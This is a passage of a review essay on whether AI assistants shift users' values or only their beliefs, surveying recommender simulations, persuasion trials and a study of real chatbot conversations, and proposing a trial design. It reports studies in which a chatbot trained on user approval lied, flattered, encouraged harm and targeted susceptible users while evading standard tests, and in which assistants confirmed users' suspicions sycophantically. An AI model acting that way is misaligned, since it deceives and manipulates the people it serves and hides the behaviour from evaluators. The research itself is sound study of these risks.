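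The effects can spread to institutions. If laws and customs follow the values of the population, and those values trail behind, society as a whole changes more slowly. The long-run pace of change is

pace = v / (1 + (κ / k) × (1 + α / λ)),

where v is the pace that outside forces such as technology would set and κ is how quickly institutions follow public values. With κ equal to k, society moves at half of v if assistants have no pull, a third if α equals λ, and a seventh if α is five times λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

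Assistants can also make groups more alike. Suppose two communities would do best with values at +1 and −1. If people respond equally strongly (0.05) to their own circumstances and to members of the other community, the communities settle at +0.33 and −0.33. If every assistant also pulls its user towards a value of 0 chosen by its developer, with a strength of 0.1, they settle at +0.2 and −0.2, further from the values that suit them.

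As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence on a user who falls behind and restore it once the user has caught up. In their simulations, this works best if the assistant also updates its picture of the user faster. Otherwise, when its influence returns, it pulls the user back toward the old picture. But to detect that a user has fallen behind, the assistant needs information about which values suit the new conditions. They admit that a real system would need indirect signs of this. In DR-MDP terms, the assistant would be relying on a privileged reward.

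The theorem also depends on the assumption that assistants influence people in only one way, by pulling them towards the past. An assistant that told people about new conditions, or introduced them to others who had adapted, might speed up change instead.

The proposed remedy could also do harm, because the model treats a user who resists change on principle like one who is stuck. If a society began to reward hostility towards a minority, an assistant following the remedy would drop a tolerant user's older values, even though keeping them might protect people.

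## Whether AI systems change people's values or only their beliefs

Models of assistants that hold their users back assume that assistants can influence values. The evidence on this ranges from simulations to records of real conversations. Most researchers have measured factual beliefs or attitudes to a policy, and very few have measured values directly.

### Recommenders with simulated users

Early work concerned systems that choose news or videos. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system meant to predict users' clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" if it exists but the learning method does not respond to it. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click normally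 cannot learn that changing a user improves its later predictions.

They showed that an apparently harmless change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Zero was the best prediction for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary learners stayed close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often predicted more than 0.5 for that number, because those that did so by chance scored better later and got copied.

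Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article at the top of the page increased the user's interest in its topic. Over 20 runs, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

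The researchers programmed the simulated users to change, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify influence, but not that real recommenders change anyone. It is also unclear whether the simulated change is in values or beliefs. "Interest" means how likely a user is to click on a topic, but the psychological finding behind it is that people think a fake news story is more accurate once they have seen it, which would be a change of belief.

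Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted to predict such changes before a company puts a recommender into use, and to compare them with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same user both with and without a recommender, so they estimate both from old records:

1. They train a neural network on records of which items users saw and which they picked. The network estimates each user's current preferences, on the assumption that people pick items by a logistic rule like the one in the Bradley-Terry model.
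2. To test a new recommender, they let it choose the next list of items, simulate the user's pick, add both to the user's history and repeat.
3. To estimate what would have happened without a recommender, they run the same simulation with one that chooses items at random. They call the result "natural preference shifts".

The random recommender is a substitute for the ideal baseline, which is the preferences someone would develop if they could see and take in everything available. Random choice removes the system's control over what people see, but a year of random videos is not the same as a year without a video site.

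Their training method then scores each item by the user's current preferences, their initial ones and their natural ones. In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle. Suppose items are too, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between item and preference. A user's preference starts at 130° and would naturally drift to 110°. A recommender that moves it to 250° and shows items at 250° gets the maximum engagement of 1. But those items score −0.5 by the initial preference and −0.77 by the natural one, which brings the total to −0.27. A recommender that leaves the preference at 130° and shows items there scores 1 + 1 + 0.94 = 2.94.

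In tests on 1,000 simulated users, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement and −1.09 when judged by users' natural preferences. Adding the two extra scores to its training avoided most of the unwanted change and raised the natural-preference score to 4.57, but lowered engagement by about 30%, to 5.28.

These simulated users adjust their tastes partly to what they expect the site to show them, so their beliefs help cause the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and that "preference" in their model means whatever explains the next choice. A company could use the method to detect that its recommender was changing people, but not to tell whether it was misinforming them or changing what they cared about.

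### Chatbots trained for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, applied the same concern to chatbots. They trained a small language model to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by another language model. Depending on the setting, the model falsely told users that a booking had succeeded, agreed with extreme political views or encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful.

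In the therapy-like setting, the researchers varied how many users would reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would, the model learned to recognise them from background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Measuring average behaviour would hardly reveal the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed it. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

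Williams and colleagues measured the approval of simulated users, not changes in real people. A real user who heard the lie about the booking would form a false belief. The simulated therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, so the model went along with an existing desire rather than creating a new one. The results show that a model trained on approval can find susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real people would respond this way.

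### Persuading people about policies

Experiments on conspiracy theories measured factual belief most directly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites work in which conversations with a language model durably reduced people's belief in such theories.

Larger trials have mostly measured attitudes to policies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved attitudes 9.4 points further than in the control group. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

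The researchers compared eight ways of arguing. Facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

These results suggest that new beliefs account for much of the change, but the evidence is indirect because the outcome was agreement with the policy, not belief in the claims. A fact can also remind people of something they knew but had not considered important. The weak effect of moral reframing is little evidence on whether AI can change values, because the technique appeals to values people already have.

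About 19% of the models' claims were inaccurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share was 38% when the researchers told it to use facts and 22% when they told it to argue in other ways. Some of the new attitudes therefore probably rested on false beliefs and might have reversed if those beliefs had been corrected.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across conditions, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted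 for 75%. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

This project also has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the policies again, and the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The pattern resembles the settled dispositions in long-running surveys, but it doesn't show what faded. People may have forgotten the claims, heard the other side or stopped giving weight to a concern the conversation had made prominent.

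In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour, including donations and effort on a task that raised money. Giving money is better evidence of a real change than a rating, but it still depends on both beliefs and values. The AI in the Save the Children experiment had explained what a small gift can achieve, so people may have given more because they thought their money would do more good, without caring more about children. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

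An assistant can also influence people without openly arguing with them. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people wrote about a public debate with help from an AI that favoured one side. Both their texts and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. Most did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. One possible explanation is that people infer their attitudes partly from what they have done, including what they have just written. If so, their opinions changed without their learning anything about the issue, but their values may not have changed either.

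### Moral judgements

Two groups of researchers say that chatbots changed people's morality. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. The average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms.

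The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme answers tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. The control ratings mixed high and low answers, so these shifts could have cancelled out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation for their results. But they measured judgements of a few particular acts, so participants might have judged the manager more leniently because the chatbot led them to believe the relative had hidden strengths.

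Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to measure the principles behind people's judgements. One of their chatbots argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas about harming someone. In ten, the harm would produce a greater benefit, so the two approaches conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small and both approaches reject the harm. A standard method called process dissociation then estimates two tendencies:

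U = share of harms rejected when the approaches agree − share rejected when they conflict

D = share rejected when they conflict / (1 − U).

U measures how much the person responds to consequences, and D how much they otherwise reject harm. Someone who rejects nine of ten harms when the approaches agree and five of ten when they conflict has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83.

In the first experiment, with 124 people, D was 0.90 standard deviations higher among those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot than among those who had talked to the other one. Two weeks later the gap was 0.53. U was higher in the other group, by 0.98 at first and 0.73 two weeks later. In the second experiment, with 274 people, both chatbots also had clear effects compared with a group that judged the dilemmas alone.

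Participants gave these judgements on the same dilemmas they had discussed. In the first experiment, they did so both immediately afterwards and two weeks later. They may have remembered the answers to twenty cases without adopting a general principle. In the second experiment, people with a higher D were less willing to support new policies such as compulsory vaccination, which Lyu and colleagues attribute partly to the rule-based chatbot. But nobody measured D before the conversations, and people who think in terms of rules may already have opposed these policies.

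A change in factual beliefs could also change both scores. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a harm because they doubt it would bring the promised benefit. Suppose a conversation raised such doubts in the person above, who then rejected seven of the conflicting cases instead of five. U would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and D would rise from 0.83 to 0.88, even though the person's moral principles had not changed.

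### A questionnaire about values

Rahman and colleagues came closest to measuring values themselves. In each of three rounds, their 200 American participants read a real person's dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, wrote advice, and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. The questionnaire describes people who care about different things, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them.

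In the second round, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without making recommendations or promoting values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. To measure priorities, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their individual ratings, since someone who rates everything a 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything a 3. They compared personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as security and concern for others.

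People who talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) towards personal values, compared with those who only read the summary. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

New facts about a stranger's job offer should not affect how ambitious people say they are, so belief change is an unlikely explanation. But priorities that return to normal within minutes are not new values in the usual sense. Dietrich and List would probably say that the conversation briefly made some concerns more salient. The people who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra time from that of the conversation.

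The result still matters for collecting feedback, because an assistant that asks for a rating at the end of a conversation may record priorities that the conversation has just shifted. For an assistant trying to learn lasting values, this shift is noise that the assistant helped cause and that may always push the ratings in the same direction.

### Beliefs and value judgements in real conversations

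*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary chatbot use, unlike trials in which researchers choose the topic. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A version of Claude rated each relevant conversation separately for three risks: that it could give the user false beliefs, that the user was handing over moral judgements to the AI, and that the user was handing over actions that depend on their values. In tests, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

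A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. A severe risk of distorted value judgements was less common, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. There were signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements.

The findings don't show that Claude changes beliefs but not values, because the researchers' methods would miss a real change in values. The researchers could recognise a distorted belief when a user acted on it, for instance by confronting an imagined conspirator. To recognise a distorted value judgement, they needed the user to express regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret. They also counted a value judgement as distorted when it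 didn't fit the person's own values. This definition covers a user who adopts the AI's verdict on their marriage against their own standards, but not a user whose standards have changed.

The two categories also overlap. An assistant that tells a user their partner is a narcissist both makes a claim about the partner's psychology and condemns the partner. Sharma and colleagues accept that such judgements of character can belong to either category, depending on how close they are to a question of what is good.

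Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter and agree, was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs. Users often presented a suspicion, such as that someone was watching them, and asked the assistant to confirm it. The assistant did, and they built further claims on its answer. These users already held the suspicion before the conversation, and there was no control group to show how much it would have grown anyway.

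In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports part of what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, because it suggests that real people also sometimes reward answers that could harm them. A system trained on such ratings could learn to give more of those answers. However, the higher ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

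### A trial that could tell the two apart

None of these experiments tracked both the participants' values and their beliefs about the relevant facts. The longest follow-up measured attitudes to policies, and the experiment that used a values questionnaire took the typical participant about half an hour.

Suppose that people rate a plan to close a shopping street to cars, and that a person's support on a scale from 0 to 100 is

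support = 70 − k × d,

where d is the percentage by which they expect the shops' takings to fall and k is how much they mind such losses. Someone who expects a fall of 10% and has k = 2 gives the plan 50. After talking to an assistant they give it 60, either because they now expect a fall of only 5% or because they mind the losses half as much. Suppose the true figure is 10%. The table shows how two further measurements could separate these explanations.

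| What happened | Support after the conversations | Support if asked to assume a 10% fall | Support after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person now expects a 5% fall | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| The person minds the losses half as much | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The person expects a 5% fall and rejects the correction | 60 | 50 | 60 |

Because some people may reject the correction, the trial would also have to ask what they believe. It could work like this:

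1. Before any conversation, participants rate the plan, estimate the fall in takings and fill in a values questionnaire. They do this twice, a few days apart, so that the researchers can measure noise.
2. A lottery assigns them to one of three groups. One talks to an assistant that argues from facts, another to an assistant that argues about what matters in a town without making new factual claims, and the control group to an assistant that discusses something unrelated. Each group has a conversation every week for three months.
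3. Participants then answer all the questions again, and also say how they would rate the plan if takings fell by 10%.
4. The researchers check the assistants' claims and send everyone the same accurate fact sheet, with corrections of anything false. A random half receive it immediately and the rest a month later.
5. Everyone answers again just before the second half receive the fact sheet, and once more after a year.

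Researchers would not have to instruct an assistant to lie, since persuasive models already make false claims. Participants should know in advance that the assistant may try to change their minds. Waiting a month to correct a mistake about shop takings does little harm, and the delay lets the researchers separate the effect of the correction from the ordinary fading of persuasion over time.

A person whose support stays at 60 after accepting the correction may still have another new belief, for example that the street would be safer for children. The researchers could ask for reasons and add a question about a different plan, such as an out-of-town shopping centre that would cost the same shops 10% of their takings. Someone who now minds such losses less should also object less to that plan. The general questionnaire might miss this change, because a person can care less about shopkeepers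 without caring less about other people. Reflecting on one's values can change them, so some participants in each group should see the values questions only at the end.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose participants' support has a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their first answers. The trial would then need about 1,570 people per group who stayed to the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting difference of 2 points, about what remained in the longest follow-up. If about 69% stayed, as in that follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,300 people per group.

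Even a year-long trial would be too short to detect the slow changes that the Dutch survey found over twelve years. Many people in the control group would already use AI assistants in their daily lives, so the trial could show the effect of adding one more assistant, but not how their values would have developed without any.
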